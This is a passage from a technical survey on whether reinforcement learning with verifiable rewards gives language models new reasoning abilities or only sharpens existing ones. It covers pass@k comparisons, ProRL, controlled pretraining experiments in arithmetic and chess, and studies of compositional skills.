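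Formatting accounts for much of the improvement. In a breakdown of GSM8K results for the same Qwen model, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that it had already solved but presented in a form the strict grader rejected. Another 12.3 points, about two fifths of the gain, came from problems it had previously got wrong. A "good solution" near the starting weights can therefore be one that only puts the answer in the right place. GRPO's gains also included a large share of formatting fixes.

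The experiment fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning needs very little information. Identifying the best of 5,000 random copies takes about 12 bits, and identifying the best 50 takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. That can be enough only because pretraining has placed many useful models close together. RandOpt did essentially nothing for networks without pretraining or for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and its gains became large only at around 1.5 billion weights. In a toy version that used simple curves in place of text, the thicket appeared when pretraining covered many kinds of curve, but the copies were all much alike when it covered only one.

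Gan and Isola take this to mean that once pretraining is good enough, the choice of post-training method matters little. Their results support that for tasks the starting model can already partly do, but don't show how far random guessing can take a model beyond its existing abilities. The gains also flattened out with more guesses and with larger models. RandOpt selects copies by their differences in score, so it has no basis for choosing among them on a problem that every copy fails. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require moving well away from the starting weights, where good solutions are rare again and only a more structured search would find them.

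## Can a model solve problems after reinforcement learning that it could not solve before?

If reinforcement learning (RL) only selects from what a model can already do, then the starting model should, with enough attempts, solve every problem the RL-trained model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in April 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, comparing models before and after RL at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Much of the later dispute is about how to interpret their result.

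### The crossing curves

Most of the trained models were public ones that other groups had made.

| Area | Starting models | RL training | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion weights), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
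| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

In mathematics, RL started directly from the base model. In the other two areas it started from a model with some fine-tuning, so the RL model is compared with that fine-tuned model. Both models in each comparison got the same prompt, without worked examples. The largest number of attempts, $k$, was 128 on most of the bigger mathematics sets and 1,024 on AIME and AMC.

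With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored higher, and the strongest led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. As the number of attempts $k$ grew, the starting models improved faster and overtook the trained models after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming and image problems.

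The RL-trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the number solved fell from 23 before RL to 20 after, including one that had not been solved before.

By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from R1's trajectories, scored well above its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every $k$. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns" and leaves the trained models' abilities "bounded by those of their base models". They attribute this limit to weak exploration in the vast space of possible texts, and suggest that larger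 scale or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

In a more controlled experiment, the group trained Qwen2.5-7B itself on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 similar problems for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
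| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came afterwards. By step 450 the model had lost about 43 more test problems than it had gained. But this narrowing did not occur in all of the paper's experiments. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, the models trained with each one scored slightly higher than the starting model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

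### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given a thousand attempts can guess a correct answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue's group anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts.

| Hand-checked problems | Starting model | After RL |
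|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: problems with at least one sound solution | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The group left out another AIME problem because the starting model had skipped steps and they could not decide whether its reasoning was valid. Guessing also can't explain the crossing in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

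In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue that the metric is at fault. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 graded each one several times.

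Wen's group found the same crossing as Yue's group on ordinary pass@k. The trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K at every $k$ on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The lead was largest on AIME 2025, which is newer than the base model's training data. There was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, which Wen's group attributes to the training data, which consisted of math problems with whole-number answers.

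They also explain how a reward for answers alone can favour good reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

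where $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $p_c = 0.3$, sound rollouts get about +1.0 and flawed ones about −0.43, although the verifier never looks at the reasoning.

That argument is about sharpening, in which training makes sound reasoning more common when some rollouts already contain it. The measured lead on AIME is better evidence for discovery, because at 1,024 attempts the trained model reaches sound solutions to more problems. The strength of this evidence depends on the grader. An automatic grader that tends to reject terse or untidy working would underrate the base model, and Wen's group acknowledges that theirs makes mistakes in both directions. The hand checks are more trustworthy but cover only a few dozen problems. Together, they suggest that lucky guesses inflate the base model's score on the hardest short-answer problems but explain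 little of the crossing elsewhere.

### Solutions that nobody would see

Another complaint about pass@k concerns reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. Pass@k is then a weighted average of Cover@τ over all levels of reliability:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

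All success rates carry equal weight when $k=1$, but about 92% of the weight falls on success rates below 1% when $k=256$. Raising a problem's success rate from 1% to 90% therefore adds only 0.08 to its pass@256 score, even though it makes a single answer far more likely to be correct.

Yue's group used pass@k to measure what a model could do at all, not how useful it was. Rare solutions therefore count, since further training or a search with a verifier might make them common. They concede that with an astronomically large $k$ even random typing would solve everything, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. Both points are fair. A fall in pass@256 is evidence that later training or search has fewer correct solutions to build on, but only weak evidence that the model has become worse at mathematics in a way a user would notice.

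### Longer training on more varied tasks

The RL runs that Yue's group examined were short, and most covered a single subject. In May 2025 a team at NVIDIA released ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, to test longer training. The team used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, among other tasks. To keep the outputs varied, they penalised drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaced that copy with the current model. They trained a later version for 3,000 steps. The team reported that on some tasks the starting model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model often succeeded. They took this as evidence of new solution paths, though their published curves stopped at 256 attempts.

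In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave the same models far more attempts per problem, 4,096 or 8,192 in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 elsewhere, and counted the questions each model solved at least once. Several of these researchers had worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
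|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model may solve a very hard question in one batch of attempts and miss it in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and losses outnumber gains in every row, by about four to one for ProRL.

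Several of ProRL's most impressive results were sharpening. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model solved 96% of the questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to 40% with 1,024. The ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts on three tasks, which were a simplified, one-dimensional version of the ARC pattern puzzles, boxnet, and graph colouring with 20 vertices. Of the 48 questions that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. This partly supports the ProRL team's idea that RL can add more where earlier training left more to learn, but the gains are few.

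ProRL started from a model already trained on R1's trajectories, so the comparison shows what RL adds after distillation, not what it adds to a model trained only on ordinary text.

Longer training also brought diminishing returns. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's average mathematics score was 61.69 after 3,000 steps and rose only to 62.02 with more of the same training. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 brought the score to 62.85 in 134 steps. These averages can't show whether the model solved any problem it couldn't solve before.

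Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with RL and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, to see whether fine-tuning would lose as many solvable problems. On Minerva, the RL model could solve 12 questions that the original model could not, but lost 34 that it could. The fine-tuned model gained 28 and lost 18. The RL model scored higher with one attempt per question (40.8% against 36.0%) but much lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%). This agrees with the contrast Yue's group drew between RL and distillation.

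### Counting steps or counting solutions

Even a problem that goes from no successes to many may not show that a model has learned anything new. Take a harder version of the fifteen-step problem described earlier, with 20 steps, each of which the starting model gets right with probability 0.1. Its chance of solving the whole problem is

$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the starting model gets each one right with probability 0.1. Its chance of solving the problem is $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$, so even 16,384 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the probability to 0.95 per step, the chance becomes $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, and 16 attempts will nearly always include a success. On a pass@k chart, the starting model's curve would stay near zero while the trained model's rose to nearly 100%. A critic of ProRL can reasonably say that going from 10% to 95%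 on steps the starting model could already take is not what people mean by a new solution path.

Whether this is sharpening or discovery depends on whether we count steps or whole solutions. Each step became 9.5 times as likely, but the model could already take every step, so at that level RL only sharpened what was there. The whole solution was too unlikely for any computer on Earth to sample before RL, and it now appears in one of every three attempts. That is discovery, if discovery means reaching a solution the model would practically never have produced. Whole solutions are also what matter to anyone who wants the problem solved. Counting steps is more useful for predicting what RL can do next, because it implies that RL will struggle on any problem that requires a step the model never takes.

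One could tell the cases apart by giving the starting model the first part of a successful solution and checking how often it continues correctly. Yue's group did something close to this by measuring the starting model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. Perplexity is low when a model predicts each token well from the ones before it. The starting model could predict these solutions about as well as the more typical of its own. But perplexity is an average per token, so it measures how predictable the steps are rather than how probable the whole solution is. A 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about $10^{-79}$, and so does any ordinary text of that length and perplexity. Whether a problem is within reach depends on the combined probability of all its correct solutions, which only sampling can estimate. The perplexity test therefore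 supports the claim that the starting model could already produce the individual steps, but it doesn't establish whether the model could already produce the full solutions.

To learn the 20-step problem, RL would need shorter problems of the same type, or credit for partial progress. Sun, Cao and colleagues tried giving partial credit in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), using puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, an old browser game about building machines that sort robots by coloured tape. They invented a programming notation for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in training. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts.

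Ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with hardly any program passing every test. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%, on test puzzles as well.

This is the clearest case of discovery by RL among these experiments, and it needed a reward more detailed than pass or fail. Once a few programs passed every test, the rest of the training was sharpening. The puzzles also came from one template, so the model had to find a single strategy that worked for all of them. In the same study, trained models did fairly well on harder variants of a task and on combinations of skills they had practised separately, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of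 solution.

### What later experiments found

By mid-2026 several groups had seen the same crossing and were asking why it happens. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. In this setting, continuing ordinary training made the narrowing worse. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

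Their explanation is arithmetic. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the best estimate of the success rate is 1/8, and then

$$\text{pass@}256 = 1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 10^{-15}$$

If at least one of eight rollouts solves a problem, pass@256 already counts it as solved, and further training on it can only narrow the range of the model's outputs. Most updates nevertheless go to such problems. In one experiment, training only on problems where all eight rollouts failed raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO gives no training signal when every rollout fails, but the method in this experiment gives each failure a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from the attempts it just made.

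*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses occur on problems the starting model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight rollouts per pass, it has a 67% chance of no success in the first five passes. By then it may have settled on a wrong approach, making the right one even rarer.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a model can gain the ability to solve some problems even when it solves fewer in total after RL. On three held-out benchmarks, the starting model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems. After two passes of ordinary RL, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once. Most of the 70 are weak evidence of a gain. If training did not change the model's success rate on a problem, a single success in two batches of 256 attempts would be as likely to fall in the second batch as in the first. Five successes would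 all fall in the second batch only 3% of the time, but just 3 of the 265 problems had that many. The evidence of losses is stronger, because by the end of training the model failed 152 problems that the starting model had solved, including 32 that the starting model had solved at least five times.

Changing the order or choice of training problems seems to help more. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary RL left average pass@256 slightly below the starting models', but a curriculum made 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems solvable within 256 attempts. The starting models would presumably have solved some of these too if given another 256 attempts. Chen's group got a smaller effect from a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. With 256 attempts per problem, its model solved three more of the 30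 AIME 2025 problems than the starting model did. On the other three benchmarks, it matched the starting model or beat it by less than half a point.

The measurement Yue's group made in 2025 has therefore held up. RL with a pass-or-fail reward, applied to mathematics that the starting model has already been trained on, mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and loses some rare ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) gives a small example, using 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, and got right after RL. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 sampled attempts.

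RL can train a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Results on the Manufactoria puzzles show this, and the few tasks on which ProRL kept its lead are weaker evidence for it. Hu and colleagues suggest that studies may have reached conflicting results because only some of the models had already learned the basic skills for RL to combine.

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion weights, many of them built on Qwen2.5 from 2024. Running the same test on a leading commercial model would require the checkpoint from just before RL, which companies seldom release, and thousands of attempts at problems that the checkpoint usually fails.

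## What do experiments that control the whole training history show?

When a public model solves new problems after reinforcement learning (RL), outsiders can't tell where its method came from. The model may have learned the method during RL, or it may have seen thousands of examples in pretraining and needed only a little RL to start using it. Most developers don't publish their pretraining data. Olmo 3's data are public, but searching 5.9 trillion tokens for a way of reasoning is much harder than searching for a phrase. Repeating a full-size pretraining run with one kind of data removed would answer the question, but few can afford to do it.

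Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they generate or select themselves. Zhao's group did this to trace which answer format RL amplifies. Two later studies vary the amount and difficulty of training at each stage, which shows how each stage's contribution depends on the others.

### Word problems with a known number of steps

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems. A program builds each problem from a dependency graph, whose nodes are quantities and whose arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. In a simplified version of one example, Westhaven has 3 high schools, as many elementary schools as high schools, and 2 medical schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools altogether. How many medical schools does Brightford have?

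The answer is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The graph has one arrow from high schools to elementary schools, three arrows into Westhaven's total, and one from that total to Brightford. The paper measures difficulty as

$$\text{op}(\mathcal{G}) = |\mathcal{E}|$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of arrows in the graph $\mathcal{G}$, so this problem has difficulty 5. The paper calls this the number of operations, although the five arrows here stand for two additions and two copied values. The same graph can also become a story about animals in a zoo or tickets at a film festival, so the researchers can change the difficulty without changing the setting, and the other way round.

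The model was trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, each with a full solution. It could then solve nearly all problems of that size within 128 attempts, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. A program checked each written solution and marked it correct only if every intermediate quantity and the final answer were right, so the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on AIME could not inflate these scores.

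From this starting model, the researchers ran GRPO separately on four sets of about 200,000 problems.

| Operations in the RL problems | Relation to pretraining | Reward during RL |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 (8–10 in the paper's appendix) | inside the range | soon levelled off |
| 9–12 | partly beyond it | rose substantially |
| 11–14 | just beyond it | rose substantially |
| 17–20 | far beyond it | soon levelled off |

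On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problem set it used. Yue's group found the same pattern in public models. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which had not appeared at any stage of training.

Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". It consists of problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but sometimes solves when given many attempts. These problems produce the mix of successes and failures that GRPO learns from. The researchers advise developers to choose RL problems by testing the model, and to retest it as it improves, because the range of useful problems shifts.

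They also argue that this resolves the conflict between earlier studies. Those that found only sharpening tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that found discovery used puzzles it hardly covers. Their own results support this, though the discovery they observed was limited to carrying out longer chains of familiar steps. A problem with 18 operations uses the same additions and multiplications as one with 8.

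In another experiment, the researchers kept the RL problems fixed at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of pretraining data that came from the hardest problems in the pretraining range, from almost none to half. Increasing that share always improved the final model, but RL added less once pretraining covered the hard problems well. RL added the most, over 22 points of pass@128 on the hardest tests, when those problems made up 20% of the pretraining data. The same RL run can therefore account for much or little of a model's ability, depending on what pretraining covered.

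### How much exposure a new setting needs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether RL can transfer a skill to an unfamiliar setting. They pretrained models mainly on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, and added only the simplest school problems, those with 2 operations. They then ran RL on both settings equally, at all difficulties.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems after RL |
|---|---|
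| none or 0.1% | RL failed to transfer the skill |
| 1% or more | strong results, even at 20 operations |

With enough exposure to simple school problems, pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The models learned long chains of reasoning from the zoo problems and needed the school problems only to connect that skill to the new vocabulary. On longer problems, their correct solutions also became less similar in structure to the zoo problems, so the models were not just repeating old solutions with new nouns.

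The 1% threshold should not be treated as a constant. In a pretraining run of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice with two-step sums. The content of the examples also matters. In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range of difficulty, and RL on zoo problems alone then improved the model on school problems. When pretraining instead contained 1% simple school problems, RL had to include some school problems to improve the model on them. There was little transfer when they made up 1% or less of the RL data, but at 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points.

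### Mid-training against reinforcement learning at equal compute

To compare the two stages at equal compute, Zhang and colleagues converted RL into an equivalent number of training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N \cdot r \cdot L_{\text{total}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of RL problems, $r$ is the number of rollouts for each problem (6), and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the length allowed for a problem and its solution (2,048 tokens). The factor 5/3 accounts for the compute used to generate the rollouts and check them against a reference model, as well as to train on them. One RL problem therefore takes as much compute as mid-training on 20,480 tokens.

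Mid-training and RL used the same kinds of problems, mostly with 11 to 14 operations. Mid-training trained the model on full solutions, while RL rewarded the model's own attempts. The researchers compared mid-training alone, RL alone, and three mixtures that gave RL 20%, 50% or 80% of the compute.

On test problems with 11 to 14 operations, mid-training alone and the mixture with 20% RL did better than the mixtures dominated by RL. The 20% mixture had the best pass@1 at every budget. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the hardest tested, the mixture with 80% RL had the best pass@1, and combining mid-training with RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. For pass@128, 80% RL was best at the equivalent of 4.2 billion tokens, and RL alone was best from 8.4 billion upwards.

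Supervised training on solutions therefore took less compute to teach a model to solve problems like those in its training data, while RL was better for extending its ability beyond them. A modest amount of mid-training still helped RL get started, but it mattered less when there was enough compute for a long RL run.

There are two reasons for some caution about the headline figure. First, the main text describes the two extremes as 1 billion tokens of mid-training and 100 RL steps of 1,024 problems, but by the paper's own formula those RL steps are equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens. The appendix lists consistent budgets and reports the same general pattern. Second, the comparison doesn't count the effort of producing worked solutions, because a program writes them, but for real research problems somebody has to find the solutions first.

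### Chess from the first game to the last puzzle

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran the whole training pipeline on chess, where software can judge every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games from the website Lichess, written as text with four tokens per move. In SFT, the models learned to reason entirely in chess moves, writing out several possible continuations of a game and then choosing one. RL used puzzles with a single correct line of play and gave a reward of 1 only if the model found every move. The researchers removed from the pretraining data any game that contained a puzzle position.

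A pretrained model with 200 million weights proposed the continuations in the reasoning traces, and a chess engine picked the best one as the answer. No teacher trained with RL contributed to the traces, which removes a complication that affects distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Students with fewer than 200 million weights still learned from a stronger model's traces.

Shen's group ran RL from 36 pretrained checkpoints of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, and fitted one formula to the results:

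$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the share of moderately hard puzzles that the model solves in one attempt. $N$ is now the number of weights, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, and $L_{\text{pt}}$ the pretraining loss on games the model has not seen. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute used for RL, counted in arithmetic operations, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount fixed at $10^{20}$. When a run uses that amount, the second term is zero, so $f$ is the expected value of $R$. The function $g$ is the gain in $R$ from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

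The fitted curve for the first term is roughly

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 130\, e^{-12.85 L}$$

Lowering the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 would therefore raise the expected score after RL from 14% to 24%. The second term depends mainly on the amount of pretraining data. Using ten times as many pretraining tokens adds about 1.7 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while using ten times as many weights adds about 1 point.

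Pretraining loss closely predicted the score after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at a small amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the reference amount. It predicted the score before RL less closely. The correlation between the number of pretraining tokens (on a logarithmic scale) and the rate of improvement during RL was 0.84. When the researchers predicted each run from the others, the typical error was 1.9 percentage points. It rose to 4.8 points when they left out every run of the largest size, so predictions for much bigger models would be far less certain.

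Because $g$ depends on pretraining, the same amount of RL compute improves a model more if it was pretrained on more games. Part of the gain during RL therefore exists only because of the earlier training, and it can't be assigned to either stage alone.

The formula describes the middle of a learning curve and cannot hold indefinitely, since no score exceeds 100%. Only the runs with 20 million weights were long enough to show where improvement would stop. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss.

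### How to divide a compute budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget must decide when to stop pretraining and start RL. For the 20-million-weight model, the measured best share for RL rose from 5% of total compute at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, extra pretraining helped more because a weakly pretrained model gained little from RL. At larger budgets, pretraining on additional games brought smaller improvements, so extra RL helped more.

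Shen and colleagues then used the formula to search through model sizes and budgets, including some they had not trained. As the budget grew, the best model size rose from 50 million to 680 million weights, and the optimal RL share rose from about 20% to 28%. The trend matters more than the exact percentages, because many splits near the optimum score almost equally well. The calculation counts arithmetic operations but not the extra time that rollouts take.

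These shares apply to a model that gets one attempt. During RL, pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, while the smallest of the four improved quickly at first and then more slowly. For the larger models, extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL. Someone who can check 16 candidate moves would therefore want a larger share for pretraining than someone who needs a single answer.

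### Which moves reinforcement learning changes

Chess has few legal moves in any position, so the researchers could measure how RL changed the probability of each one. For one model, with 50 million weights, they sampled 128 reasoning traces per position, compared the policy before and after RL, and highlighted three kinds of change.

| Change | Definition | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying a preferred correct move | the move was already among the model's top three and became more likely | dominated on easy puzzles |
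| Raising a nearly absent correct move | the move had a probability below 5% and entered the top three | more common on hard puzzles |
| Strengthening a wrong move | the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move became more likely | more common on hard puzzles |

In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability. SFT spread the probability over many candidate moves, and 750 steps of RL then made the correct move the most likely, though a different wrong move kept a large share.

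On some hard positions, RL makes the right move likely enough for the model to find, but on others it makes a mistake even more likely. This helps explain why pass@16 stays flat. These positions come from test puzzles, so RL had no chance to correct the model's mistakes on them. The model applied habits from its training puzzles, some of which did not suit the new positions.

Shen and colleagues conclude that RL does more than sharpen. They tested whether they could reproduce the policy after RL by raising every probability in the earlier policy to the same power and rescaling, which would make likely moves more likely everywhere. The best power was 1.35, but this accounted for only about 17% of the change. The result rules out uniform sharpening towards what the model already preferred, but not sharpening towards what the verifier rewards, which treats good and bad moves differently.

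The paper calls the second kind of change "tail discovery", and its threshold of 5% is generous, because the model could already find many of these moves easily through repeated sampling. A move with probability 0.04 appears at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the model would find the whole line only about once in 16,000 attempts.

During RL, the models also began to propose better moves and consider more alternatives in their reasoning traces, but they did not look further ahead. RL improved how they generated and chose between candidate moves faster than it improved long calculation.

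To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen's group pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They gave 14 checkpoints from pretraining the same SFT and RL, then tested them on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. This supports the link between pretraining and RL in ordinary language, but the experiment used only one model size, so it can't confirm the optimal split of compute.

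### Combining skills the model already has

Chess and word problems both reward longer chains of familiar steps, and several experiments isolate the ability to link such steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that change strings of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It wrote solutions with the definitions provided, then trained on the correct ones with the definitions removed. After that, it was given only the names.

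In the second stage, the model trained on single functions or on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). For comparison, another copy was trained with rejection fine-tuning, which samples the model's attempts and trains it to imitate the correct ones. The tests used functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
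| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If nesting two functions added no difficulty, the model should have solved 81% of the pairs. It solved fewer than 25%, so it lacked the ability to combine functions and learned it by practicing on pairs. Accuracy also rose from 1% to about 15% on problems with four functions. The skill transferred to the number puzzle Countdown if the model had already learned the game's basic skills, and it then solved 35% of problems that combine three skills.

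Yuan and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of mixed difficulty hide such gains, because RL can only rerank answers to the many problems that a model already solves. Their experiment controls the model's exposure to the functions but not the rest of its training history. Llama's pretraining data surely included a lot of code with nested function calls, so RL may have taught the model to apply a general habit of composing functions to the new ones.

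Their explanation fits results from other tasks. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on two separate skills often brought accuracy above 69% on each, but models then rarely solved problems that needed both. Yuan's group attributes this to the lack of a reward for combining them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy after RL on these pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

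Researchers disagree about whether models learn composition during RL. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports Yuan's group, using a model whose pretraining is fully known. The model learned simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and after RL it solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved quickly and then stalled. But in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, the ability to compose came from SFT examples that no shorter program could explain. That study used a programming language with 119 basic operations, in which the untrained model could do nothing. The results may differ because a model needs some experience of composing before RL can extend it.

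Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show that the choice of SFT examples can greatly affect the results of later RL. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to do arithmetic in a disguised number system, working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suits one of two problem types. After SFT on short problems, all versions of the model scored about 80% on those problems, but RL on longer problems then produced very different results.

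| Methods in the SFT data | Accuracy on longer problems after RL |
|---|---|
| forwards only | about 60% |
| backwards only | about 50% |
| both | at least 95% |

During RL, the model that could already use both methods learned which one to use for each problem. The other models never developed the method they lacked. The models' scores before RL were equal, so they did not predict this difference.

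### Sudden success after long failure

Sun and colleagues describe the sudden success on the Manufactoria puzzles as "grokking", which is when a network abruptly learns a general rule after long training. Their other experiments show how much this success depends on the training route.

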